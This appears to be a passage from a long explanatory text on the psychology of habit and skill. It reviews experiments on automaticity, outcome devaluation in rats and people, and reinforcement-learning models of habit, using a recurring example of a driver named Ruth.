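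Logan could argue that people take a while to switch from counting to remembering, so their curves start flat, and that this counts unfairly against the power law, which drops steeply from the first trial. Evans and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the 2000 study, tested this by adding an optional delay to both curves. They also accounted for the possibility that the exponential curve had fit better only because it was more flexible. The exponential curve with a delay still fit best in a clear majority of the tasks, so Logan's race model is probably wrong about how individual people speed up. This doesn't affect his main evidence that people remember answers, which comes from what happened when the letters changed.

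Rickard had raised another problem in 1997, using invented arithmetic tasks. By about the sixtieth time people saw a problem, they had switched completely from calculating the answer to remembering it. The power law held for the calculated trials and the remembered trials separately, but not for all the trials together. Rickard's explanation is that a person either calculates or remembers on each trial, whereas on Logan's account someone who answers from memory can still be calculating at the same time.

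### Using both rules and examples

People can use both rules and remembered answers, and Anderson and colleagues found signs of both in the experiments with skydiving and other sports. As the last section described, participants gradually became faster in the direction they had practised, even with new dates, which suggests they were using rules. But they were also faster on problems they had seen before, which suggests they were remembering answers. On the last day of the second experiment, they took 6.33 seconds on repeated problems and 6.80 seconds on new ones.

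Anderson and colleagues conclude that people use four methods, which overlap in time. At first, a participant answers by analogy with the example she memorized. Next, she puts the pattern into words ("two days later and one hour earlier"). With more practice, she acquires a production rule, and when a problem comes up often enough, she remembers the answer.

By the end of the second experiment, participants could not recall 37% of the examples they had started from, but they were making errors on only 3% of the problems. People can evidently keep a skill after forgetting the examples they learned it from. But participants who had forgotten an example might still have been able to state the pattern in words, so the result does not show that they were relying only on an automatic rule.

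The third experiment shows that relying on remembered answers can make people slower or less accurate on other problems. One group practised only two problems for each sport, over and over, while another never repeated a problem. When both groups then had to solve new problems, the first took 11.2 seconds on average and the second 9.6. A third group practised a mixture in which one problem made up half the trials for each sport. They were quick on that problem, but on the others they made errors 8 to 10% of the time, compared with less than 4% for the group that never repeated a problem. Some of their wrong answers were the day or hour that belonged to the repeated problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants had come to give the familiar answer without checking whether it fitted the question.

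### How much of the reasoning is left

The three theories differ in what a practised person still has to check before she acts:

| Theory | What practice stores | What has to match | What she no longer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's compilation | A rule for what to do | Her goal and what she perceives | Facts she used to recall |
| Soar's chunking | A rule that summarizes what the solution depended on | Her goal and the features in the summary | Her background knowledge, and anything the summary missed |
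| Logan's instances | An answer, once for each time she gave it | The same problem and the same goal | Every step that led to the answer |

A wrong remembered answer affects only the case it was stored for, so the theory on which least survives is not the one on which a mistake does most harm. A participant who wrongly learns the rule that the second skydiving session is one hour later will get every date wrong, but if she has only memorized one wrong answer, she will still work out the other dates correctly. An overgeneral chunk in Soar is more like the faulty rule, because it applies wherever its conditions hold, including in situations the person has never met.

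Remembered answers can persist after they stop being correct, however. Suppose that Ruth has chosen the bridge on a hundred evenings, and that roadworks then double the crossing time. She works out that the ring road is now faster and takes it. The next evening she has a hundred memories of choosing the bridge and one of choosing the ring road. If each memory is equally likely to be retrieved first, the ring road will come to mind first about once in 101 times. Logan allows that a person can notice that her memories conflict and go back to the algorithm, which she never lost. Adults who know their sums by heart, for example, can still count on their fingers. But the old answer may come to mind before Ruth notices the conflict.

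Logan also separates remembering from deciding whether to use what is remembered, which the other theories do not. He holds that paying attention to something familiar is enough to bring back what a person did with it before, whether or not she wants to remember it. Her goals matter afterwards, when she decides whether to use the memory. If Ruth has given up on Mary, seeing Mary's name may still bring 432-2815 to mind, but Ruth does not have to dial it.

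## Why skilled, automatic and habitual behaviour differ

Ruth can keep herself from dialling a number that comes to mind, but some kinds of practice produce responses that are harder to hold back, even when people know they get in the way. The classic demonstration comes from experiments in which people searched for letters and digits.

### Training attention

In 1977, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin gave people up to four characters to look for, then showed them 20 displays in quick succession, each with up to four characters. On half the trials, one of the targets appeared in the sequence.

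People practised in one of two ways. Under consistent mapping, targets were never distractors (characters to ignore). For example, someone might look for digits among letters on every trial. Under varied mapping, a letter that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. With varied mapping, people did worse as the number of characters grew, as if they were checking them one at a time. With consistent mapping, extra characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest one with varied mapping. Schneider and Shiffrin called the one-at-a-time checking controlled search and the process under consistent mapping automatic detection.

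The consistent condition might have been easy, though, because digits and letters are already familiar categories. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, therefore trained four new participants to find consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Across 1,500 trials, the share of targets they found rose from just over 50% to about 90%. They rehearsed the targets to themselves for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped. By the end, they did well with displays that lasted only 120 milliseconds, whereas Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds.

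The experimenters then swapped the targets and distractors, and told the participants they had done so. Performance fell well below its level before any practice. The participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time.

People with more practice did even worse. Four participants who had already done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier studies predicted that exchanging the digits and letters would make no difference. They detected both of two targets about 80% of the time before the exchange and about 20% afterwards, and they hardly improved over the next 1,584 trials. The same exchange had almost no effect on their performance in the varied-mapping task.

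Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets kept drawing attention. In a further experiment, an old target in a position that participants were supposed to ignore made them miss a real target elsewhere. With so few participants, the exact trial counts mean little, but a fall from 80% to 20% is hard to attribute to chance. Participants knew what they were looking for and wanted to find it, but their attention still went to the old targets, and they had to return to the slow search they had used as beginners. The poorer performance after the reversal is therefore evidence that a trained response can work against a person's goal, but not that the goal has changed.

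### Four features that come apart

Automatic detection was fast, took little attention and was hard to suppress, which makes it tempting to think that these properties always go together. In 1994, the psychologist John Bargh separated four things that people mean when they call a process automatic:

- Awareness: the person does not notice the process or what set it off.
- Intention: she did not mean to start it.
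- Efficiency: it takes little of her attention.
- Control: she cannot stop or change it.

Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer argued in 2006 that a process can have some of these features without the others. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, traces the opposite view to two sources. Some theorists build one feature into the definition of another, for example by saying that only conscious control is true control. Others claim that one feature requires another, for example that nobody can be conscious of something without attending to it. Moors responds to the first group by defining each feature separately. A person controls a process, for instance, if she has a goal about it and that goal causes its own fulfilment. If Ruth wants to turn left but a diversion sends her left anyway, she hasn't controlled the turn, because her goal didn't cause it. A single counterexample can refute the claim that one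 feature requires another, but nobody can check every case to prove it.

Three things Ruth does at the wheel illustrate how the features can separate:

| What she does | Is she aware of it? | Did she mean to? | Does it take little attention? | Can she stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes gear | Barely | Yes, as part of driving | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a word on a billboard | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly, once she looks at it |
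| Turns towards the office on her way to the pool | Not until later | No | Yes | Yes, if she notices in time |

All three are efficient, and someone might call any of them automatic, but only the gear change is intentional. Moors therefore recommends always saying which feature one means. This matters for the question of goals because we can't infer whether a person meant to do something from how little attention it took. We also can't infer that the action is a habit, which requires a particular combination of automatic features according to *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023).

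### Running smoothly and starting by itself

An action can be automatic in its execution, meaning that it goes smoothly once under way, or in its selection, meaning that the situation determines whether the person does it or which action she does. For example, someone who can swim without thinking about her stroke may still never go to the pool. Exercise researchers call the two kinds of automaticity execution habit and instigation habit. According to *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior*, Phillips and Gardner were the first to separate them, and in their study only instigation habit predicted how much people exercised.

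Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. Participants reported that habit had started 65% of these behaviours and helped them carry out 88%, and that 76% were in line with their intentions. At least 41% must therefore have been both started by habit and intended. Exercise was started by habit more often than other activities were, but carried out by habit less often. Someone might go to the gym every Tuesday without deciding to, for example, but then have to concentrate on each lift. These are self-reports, and people may not know what prompted their behaviour. Even so, they suggest that habit mostly starts things people would have been willing to choose.

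In *Two facets of automaticity*, a December 2025 preprint that they later revised, Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty found that people who moved more fluently responded less habitually. They measured fluency by how fast and how evenly people moved, and habit by whether people kept responding for an outcome they no longer wanted. The pattern held across five datasets covering 1,065 people: the original experiment, a preregistered replication, and three independent datasets that differed in task, type of action and length of training. If practice made the execution and selection of actions automatic through a single process, the most fluent people should also have been the most habitual.

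This is good evidence that fluency and habit are different, but much weaker evidence that becoming fluent protects a person from habit. The first version of *Two facets of automaticity* had the claim that motor automaticity "opposes habit formation" in its title, but the revised title refers only to an inverse relationship.

The difference matters because the correlation compares different people. Suppose Anna and Ben practise the same task for ten days. Anna's fluency score rises from 60 to 80, and her habitual errors rise from 4% of trials to 8%. Ben's fluency score rises from 40 to 60, and his habitual errors rise from 16% to 20%. On any given day, Anna is more fluent than Ben and makes fewer habitual errors, but practice has made both more fluent and more habitual.

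Anna might simply be more careful. A careful participant moves evenly and also remembers which outcome the experimenter has just made worthless. The preprint *Habits Need Time* gives this explanation some support, arguing that habit-like errors after short training probably come from failures of the test rather than from habits. Consistent with this, Gera and colleagues found that people stayed fluent while making habitual errors after extensive training, but that their fluency broke down during such errors after limited training. Some of the early errors may have come from people who were confused or had lost track of the rules.

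Fluency itself may also help people hold back responses that are no longer rewarded. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues gave half their participants something extra to hold in mind during the test, and those participants were worse at holding back such responses. If fluent movement frees attention, fluent people have more left to catch these errors. To test this, an experimenter could randomly assign some people to practise for smoothness, perhaps to a metronome, and others to do the same number of repetitions without this training, then compare how habitual the two groups become.

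### Habits inside a skill

Du, Krakauer and Haith argue in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans* (2022) that any of the steps between seeing something and acting on it can become habitual while the others stay flexible. At the level of these steps, they argue, the seemingly obvious contrast between a habit, such as driving the same way to work each morning, and a skill, such as driving the car, no longer holds. They propose that "habitual" and "automatic" mean the same thing when applied to a single step, namely that the person has become faster but less flexible at it.

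In their example, a red light gives a driver the goal of stopping, and that goal leads her to press the brake. If only the link from the light to the goal is habitual, she will want to stop at every red light, but she will reach for the handbrake if the pedal fails. If only the link from the goal to the pedal is habitual, she can decide to creep through a red light to let an ambulance pass, but she will push her foot down whenever she wants the car to stop, perhaps even in the passenger seat.

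Practice makes people both more automatic and more adaptable, because the parts of a skill that become automatic need less attention. A footballer may always kick with the same foot and still be inventive about where to send the ball. She no longer has to watch her feet while dribbling, so she can look up and see where the other players are.

It can also make a skill hard to change. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to group a sequence of movements in one way. When the sequences became longer, people tended to keep the old grouping through two more weeks of training, although other groupings would have worked better. Du and colleagues therefore see deliberate practice as a cycle in which a person turns an automatic step back into a deliberate one, rebuilds it and makes it automatic again. She may get worse for a while, as a high jumper presumably does when she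 switches from the straddle to the Fosbury flop.

*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) provides some of the evidence for habitual steps. Participants learned which key to press for each of four symbols and practised for up to 20 days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. Participants learned the new arrangement without much difficulty, but pressed the old keys when they had to respond very quickly. They were most likely to do this about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the symbol appeared. With more time, they pressed the new keys as they intended.

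Suppose Ruth takes a new job on the other side of town and, on her first Monday, drives to the old office. The junction may have triggered the turn directly, or her goal of getting to work may still have led to the old route, much as the goal of ringing Mary led to the old number. She had half a minute to think as she approached the junction, so shortage of time cannot explain the mistake. She was probably thinking about meeting her new colleagues, with nothing to prompt her to think about the route.

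This account may fit any result, because one can always say afterwards that some steps were habitual and others were not. It is compatible with the results of Gera and colleagues, because moving smoothly and choosing a movement are different steps, but it gives no reason to expect that people who are better at one will be less habitual in the other. Du and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether researchers can separate distinct habits within a single behaviour. Researchers have also not settled whether habit is the same as automaticity. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* calls the relationship between habits and skills unresolved, and cites a 2023 preprint by Du and Haith titled *Habits are not automatic*.

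### The pianist and the driver

Philosophers have debated much the same question, mostly by asking what goes on in an expert's mind while she performs. Suppose a pianist has played a nocturne in concert many times, always with a triumphant return of the opening melody. Tonight, halfway through, she decides to bring the melody back very quietly. An account of skill should explain both how she can do this and how Ruth, an experienced driver, can end up at the wrong office.

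Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, contrasts habit with intelligent skill. In habitual behaviour, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors". In intelligent behaviour, the person modifies each performance in light of earlier ones, noticing mistakes, keeping what works and continuing to learn. People acquire habits by drill and intelligent skills by training. By this distinction, the pianist's playing is skill because she changes what she does, and Ruth's behaviour is habit because she repeats what she did last Monday, as one would hope.

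But the pianist's skilled performance includes habits, such as the fingering she has used for years, and Ruth's habitual drive includes skill, as when she slows down for a cyclist she has never seen before. So Ryle's contrast works better for the components of a performance than for the whole, as Du and colleagues also concluded. Learning from mistakes does not cleanly separate habit from skill either, because Ruth will stop turning towards the old office after making the mistake on a few Mondays. But she failed to adjust on the first Monday, when she already knew everything she needed to know.

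The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave deliberation a much smaller role. They argued in 1986 that beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to the situation. Experts may deliberate to improve, they said, but do not work things out or consult rules while performing well. This matches what many experts say about their best performances, and it would explain why Anderson's wife had to watch her own feet to find out how she used the clutch.

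A defender of this view could say that the pianist did not deliberate at all. She heard how the hall carried the sound, and a quiet return simply felt right. That may be so, and a quick change does not prove that she reasoned. But to make the quiet return work, she has to hold back in the bars before it, so something about a passage she has not yet reached must be guiding her hands. The driver is a harder case for the Dreyfuses. As Ruth nears the junction, the road looks as it did on every working day for years. If an expert simply responds to the situation in front of her, Ruth should turn towards the old office. The Dreyfuses could reply that a new job is the sort of change that calls for deliberation. But nothing she can see on the road shows that she has changed jobs, so she has to keep that fact in mind.

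Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose that thought contributes to almost all skilled action. In their theory, called meshed control, automatic processes handle most of the details, so the expert can think about higher-level matters such as strategy and what the present situation requires. A pianist can think about how the melody should return because she no longer thinks about which key comes next. The pianist Josef Lhevinne gave similar advice in 1924, quoted in Scientific American's *Going from Good to Great with Complex Tasks*, when he wrote that "the thing to remember is the thought, not the symbols". This does not prove that every expert attends to the thought, but the advice would seem to be of little use if experts performed best with no thoughts about the music at all.

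Meshed control fits the pianist better than the other two views do, because it allows her fingers to run automatically while she can still adjust her interpretation. It can also describe Ruth's mistake. Her steering and braking were fine, but the higher-level control that should have connected the route with the new job lapsed. The theory still needs an account of when that control lapses, which can happen even to experts. If a pianist's attention drifts during a passage that occurs twice with different continuations, she can play the wrong continuation and end up back on the first page.

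## Testing whether a practised action still depends on its goal

Speed alone cannot show whether Ruth's six o'clock call to Mary still depends on her goal. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested for this dependence in rats by removing the goal and leaving the situation unchanged. Doing the same with people has been much harder, and researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

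### Spoiling the outcome

Imagine that Ruth turns in at a petrol station on her way home each evening and buys a cinnamon bun. One Saturday she eats a bun at a friend's house, is sick, and can no longer stand the thought of them. If she normally turns in because she expects a bun and wants one, she should drive past on Monday. If the sight of the petrol station is enough to make her turn in, she will do so anyway.

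Outcome devaluation tests whether an action still depends on its goal by making the outcome less valuable to the person. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), this loss of value should change the action directly only if the person knows that the action produces the outcome, can judge the outcome by what she wants now, and can use that judgement to decide what to do.

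Only the first Monday is a fair test, because if Ruth turns in, buys a bun and gags at the smell, that experience will discourage her from turning in on Tuesday. By Friday she may drive past even if she had been acting out of habit, since bad results can gradually weaken a habit too. Experimenters therefore withhold the outcome during the test, so that the person or animal has only earlier learning to go on. They also keep the test short, since people eventually notice that nothing is coming. It also matters that Ruth fell ill at a friend's house, because if she had fallen ill at the petrol station, she might avoid the place.

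Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this in hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats were later allowed to press the lever without receiving food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. So a rat's lever pressing can depend on which food it produces and whether the rat wants that food. The rats still pressed sometimes, though, and the experimenters suspected that these remaining presses were habitual.

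### Rats with more practice

Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less once they had an aversion to the food if their training had been moderate, but kept pressing if it had been extended. This became the standard evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits, although *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) notes that some recent findings conflict with it.

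The overtrained rat keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse if offered one, as Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. The refusal shows that the rat has not come to want the food again and that its wants have changed only as the experimenter intended.

Repetition alone is also not enough to produce a habit. In one experiment Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once they had an aversion to the pellets. Rats that can press freely throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Only about half of the tones had brought a pellet. When the experimenters made sure that every tone brought at least one, the rats did form a habit, while rats with the same number of rewarded presses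 but less predictable tones did not. Bouton argues that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can predict the reward.

A habit can also become goal-directed again. Bouton's laboratory gave overtrained rats an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test, and their pressing once more depended on whether they wanted the pellets. The same happened when the experimenters tested rats in a different box from the one where they had formed the habit. The rats had evidently kept their knowledge that pressing produces pellets, and had only stopped using it in the place where they practised. These results are hard to reconcile with some theorists' assumption that forming a habit erases this knowledge. Bouton compares the rats' behaviour with his own on a Sunday when he meant to drive to the grocery store but set off for his laboratory, then went to the store once he realized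 his mistake.

The change from action to habit may be more sudden than the usual group comparisons suggest. In Moore, Wang and colleagues' preprint, *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior*, animals could respond to a sound to get plain water, but they had little need to because their home cages had water that tasted worse. At first their willingness to respond fluctuated. After thousands of trials the fluctuations abruptly stopped, and the animals then always responded to the sound, even when the experimenters had devalued the water.

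### One success and five failures

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* that people form habits with longer training too. Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to win M&Ms and corn chips, with a different picture and button for each food. Every second there was a one-in-ten chance that a reward would become available, and the next press collected it. Pressing very fast therefore brought little extra food, and schedules of this kind make rats form habits sooner. One group practised for 16 minutes on one day and the other for 96 minutes over three days.

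Afterwards, each person ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, then went back into the scanner for a three-minute test in which no food appeared. The 16 people with one day of training pressed less for the food they were full of, while the 15 with three days of training pressed for it about as much as before. (The researchers excluded one other person from the three-day group as an outlier, but the result was significant either way.) Both groups' ratings of the food had fallen by similar amounts, so the three-day group had apparently kept pressing for something they no longer found pleasant.

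Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce habits through longer training. In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students wore electrodes on both wrists that could deliver an unpleasant but not painful shock. A white rectangle on the left of a screen signalled a shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing a pedal with the left foot within three quarters of a second. The right side worked the same way, and a rectangle in the middle meant no shock was coming. One group saw each rectangle twice during training, and the other saw each one 33 times.

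The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the student that this wrist was safe, and showed each rectangle three more times. They gave no shocks during this test, but the students did not know that. Responses on the disconnected side fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 on the side that was still connected, whereas a student acting purely out of habit would have kept pressing both pedals. Extra practice made no significant difference.

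On its own, this is weak evidence against habits. The longer training took only about a quarter of an hour, and the students could simply ignore one side of the screen. The data favoured the absence of a training effect by less than two to one. The other four experiments used more training and different outcomes:

| What people worked for | People | Least and most training | How the outcome lost its value |
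|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 and 96 trials per picture | The experimenter took out that earpiece |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | About 1,900 and 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 and 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

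The noise experiment showed a hint of an effect after 48 trials but not after 96. The other three experiments showed no sign of an effect. The snack experiments closely followed the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues with more people, and in each the data favoured the absence of a training effect by almost four to one.

De Wit and colleagues found a difference in the instructions that might explain the original result without any habits. They reminded their participants every day that they did not have to press for food they no longer wanted. Participants in the 2009 study heard this only on the first day, so the one-day group heard it shortly before the test and the three-day group two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor. They also wondered whether the noise and stress of the scanner had helped habits to form. But *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán,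 Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later team repeated the study in a scanner and again found no effect of longer training, and that a project involving several laboratories found none either.

Bouton suggests that people in the failed experiments may have formed habits, and that something in the procedure then switched them back to goal-directed action, much as the unexpected meal did with his rats. Alternatively, three days may have been too short for a habit to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit.

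### Ten days of digging for gold

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, trained people on their own phones rather than in a laboratory. The 133 participants could open a game whenever they liked, land a spaceship on a planet and dig for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit took eight to ten seconds and cost one unit of gold, and about one visit in three yielded 15 units.

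One group on the third day, and two others on the tenth, saw a message that the warehouse where they stored their gold was full until the next morning, so further visits that day could only lose them gold. The game had already stopped showing what each dig produced, for the same reason that experimenters give rats no food during a test.

All three groups sharply reduced their visits, but the two that trained longer cut back less. Visits fell from the day before by about 88% in the three-day group and by about 77% and 72% in the ten-day groups, based on estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

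Still wanting gold probably does not explain why the ten-day groups returned to the game more often. Just after the message, players had five seconds in a cave full of gold. Each pile cost 10 units to pick up and was worth 15, but only if they had room to store it. Players picked up less gold when the warehouse was full than when it was half full, and the length of training did not detectably change this. So the ten-day groups seem to have understood as well as the other groups that more gold was useless to them.

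There are reasons to doubt this result, though. The model the researchers planned to use did not fit the data, so they chose a different one. When they scored each person on how much she had cut back, on a scale where 1 means no pointless visits, the averages were almost the same after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45). An exploratory analysis suggested that the long-trained players fell into two clusters, one goal-directed and one habitual, so ten days may be enough for some people and not others. Players also had another reason to keep visiting, because they had to open the game at least five times a day to remain in the study, and some may have paid for extra visits to be safe.

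### When there is no time to think

People may also form habits readily but hold them back when they have time to prepare. The experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, in which people had to learn new keys for familiar symbols, supports this. People who had practised for four days pressed the old keys by mistake more often than people who had practised for one session, but only when they had little time to prepare.

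Suppose the response of pressing the old key is ready 300 milliseconds after the symbol appears, and the response of pressing the new one after 600. Someone who has to press at 400 milliseconds will press the old key, while someone who can wait until 800 will press the new one. If the experimenter lets everyone wait, nobody will make the mistake, however strong the old response is. Carelessness under time pressure would not explain why people with more practice made more of these particular mistakes, because the pressure would make both groups careless.

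Hardwick and colleagues did not strictly test devaluation, because they changed which key was correct, not how much people wanted an outcome. Luque and colleagues came closer, in an experiment that Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. After three days of training, people adjusted their responses when an outcome lost its value. When they had half a second or less to respond, but not when they had four seconds, extra practice slowed this adjustment, as if they had to overcome the old response first.

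A habit can therefore exist in someone whose actions still serve her goals. A person who passes a devaluation test when she has plenty of time may have no habit, or she may be suppressing one. In the second case, practice has given her a competing response that she needs a fraction of a second to override, but she still has her goal and can still act on it.

This explanation could explain away almost any failure to find habits, so it needs independent evidence, such as the slower responses Luque and colleagues found. A result from de Wit and colleagues also counts against its simplest version. At the end of the Amsterdam experiment, people chose which snack they still wanted to work for, then saw each picture for only 0.8 seconds at a time. Over 27 showings of each picture, they pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. Longer training again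 made no difference.

Perhaps 0.8 seconds is long enough to hold back a response. Du and Haith also found evidence that people can withhold a practised response more easily than they can replace it with a different one. If so, Ruth should find it easier to drive past the petrol station than to turn left at a junction where she has always turned right. In tests like the one with snacks, people only have to stop pressing, whereas Hardwick and colleagues asked them to press something else.

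### Reversing what the action does

Outcome devaluation changes how much a person wants the outcome, whereas contingency degradation leaves that unchanged and weakens or reverses the outcome's connection with the action. Suppose that Ruth still loves cinnamon buns, but a neighbour starts leaving two on her doorstep whenever she comes straight home. Stopping at the petrol station now leaves her with one bun fewer than going straight home, so if she stops there in order to get buns, she should start going straight home.

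Researchers measure the connection with a quantity called ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome if she acts) − P(outcome if she does not act)

In the three experiments by Molinero and colleagues, people could press a key for coins while a shape was on the screen. During training, the probability of winning coins in a given second was 0.6 if they pressed and zero if they didn't, so the difference, ΔP, was 0.6. During the test, the probability was still 0.6 if they pressed but rose to 0.9 if they didn't, so ΔP was −0.3. In a two-minute block of the test, pressing every second would win coins about 72 times, and never pressing would win them about 108 times.

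In the first experiment, 50 people practised with one shape for 24 blocks and with another for six, over three days. By the usual account, they should have found it harder to stop pressing for the more practised shape. During training, they pressed in about 90% of seconds for both shapes. During the test, they pressed in 38% of seconds for the more practised shape and 36% for the less practised one. Results from each person's first test block alone suggested that extra practice had made people more persistent. The researchers therefore planned the same comparison in advance for an experiment with 147 people, and found no sign of this effect.

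This version of the test has a weakness that a good devaluation test avoids. Nobody told the participants when the connection had changed, so they had to work it out from the coins, and some did not. People who kept pressing tended to believe that it still produced coins. Given that belief, pressing was a sensible way to pursue their goal, just as it is sensible for Ruth to drive towards a bridge that she does not know is closed.

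Molinero and colleagues conclude that the test was not sensitive enough to detect habits after three days, rather than that people had formed none. Participants had as long as they liked to adjust, and they only had to stop pressing.

### When people still want the outcome

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raise a similar problem for outcome devaluation. In the two later attempts to repeat the 2009 snack study, most people in both training groups did not adjust their pressing. The researchers suggested that a single day of training had been enough to form habits, which would explain why three days added nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full of M&Ms may want some for later, and she knows she won't have to eat her winnings on the spot.

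Experimenters had encountered a version of this problem in rats. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. A rat that has only eaten the pellets when hungry may not have learned that they are less rewarding when it is full, so its continued pressing need not be a habit.

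To make the devaluation stronger, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. In their game, 107 students collected diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. After one or three days of training, a message announced that one of the two would now reduce their pay. A computer analysis sorted the students into 71 who clearly cut back on pressing for the treasure that now cost them money and 36 who adjusted less, though most of those 36 adjusted somewhat. The first group included 40 of the 52 students with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day. If practice had been making the students habitual, a smaller share of those with three days of training should have clearly cut back. The longer-trained students may have been less confused by the message because they knew the game better.

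Students who saw less difference in appeal between the two treasures after the message also adjusted their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies and found similar correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, between changes in liking and changes in pressing. All three correlations are modest, so leftover liking may explain only some of the persistence, although a rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants a thing.

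They also found a fault in the score researchers had used to label people habitual. The score compares how much a person's pressing for each outcome changes after devaluation. Suppose someone presses once every ten seconds for each treasure during training, then stops completely for the devalued one. She has adjusted as much as anyone could, but her score barely changes because she pressed so rarely during training. Some students who never pressed for the devalued treasure during the test were still placed in the less sensitive group.

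Leftover liking could make everyone look more habitual than they are, but it does not account for the result of Tricomi and colleagues, who found a difference between two groups whose ratings had fallen by similar amounts. The better reason to doubt that result is that larger studies have failed to replicate it.

Suppose Ruth turns in at the petrol station on the Monday after her illness. If she still wants a bun, or wants one for her daughter, she is pursuing a goal. If she has no such reason and turns in anyway, the turn no longer depends on her goal. Turning in does not show that she wants a bun again, but an experimenter could test that by offering her one.

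Persisting in one of these tests does not show that someone is generally prone to habit. Nebe and colleagues compared six laboratory tasks for measuring habit, including versions of the snack task and contingency degradation. They found no evidence that the tasks measure the same thing, and no association between people's results and the habits they reported in daily life.

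## What a habit stores: values, repetitions or sequences

If Ruth turns in at the petrol station out of habit, something other than her present goal must be making her turn. Researchers have proposed three explanations. She may have stored an estimate of how good turning in has been. She may have turned in so often that the sight of the station is enough to make her do it again. Or the turn may be one step in a routine that she starts for another purpose, such as getting home.

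### A stored estimate of value

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that goal-directed actions and habits correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which computer programs learn from reward. A model-based program has a model of what each action leads to and uses it to look ahead and find the best one. A model-free program uses a look-up table instead of looking ahead. The table holds a prediction of future reward, called a cached value, for each action in each situation (Gershman, 2012).

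*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a driver at a junction. If she plans, she knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street, the fastest way to work. If she relies on a cached value, she knows only that turning left here is good.

In its simplest form, the rule for updating a cached value is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward that followed it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each time the person acts, Q moves part of the way towards the latest reward. If the reward comes only after a further step, the rule adds the value of the best next action to r. Turning in at the petrol station can therefore gain a high value even though the turn itself gives Ruth nothing to eat. This value is a prediction of buns, so it does not mean she likes turning in for its own sake.

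Looking up a number is quicker than planning, but the number does not record what the reward was. When Ruth stops wanting buns, the stored value of turning in stays the same until she turns in again and is disappointed. *Hierarchical Action Control* explains that, in the 2005 theory, a person uses whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate. Stored values are unreliable at first because they are based on few experiences, but they become more reliable with practice. This would explain why rats with more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

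### A record of repetition

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a different model in *Habits without values* (2019). They returned to an older view, on which a situation triggers a habit directly and the person does not evaluate the outcome at all. In their model, taking an action strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever it led to:

H ← H + α(a − H)

H is the repetition strength of an action in a particular situation. The value of a is 1 if the person took that action and 0 if she did something else. The formula does not include reward. The University of Warwick's *Train the brain* (2019) presents the model as an answer to the old question of how far habits come from "what we want versus what we do".

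### Fifty buns

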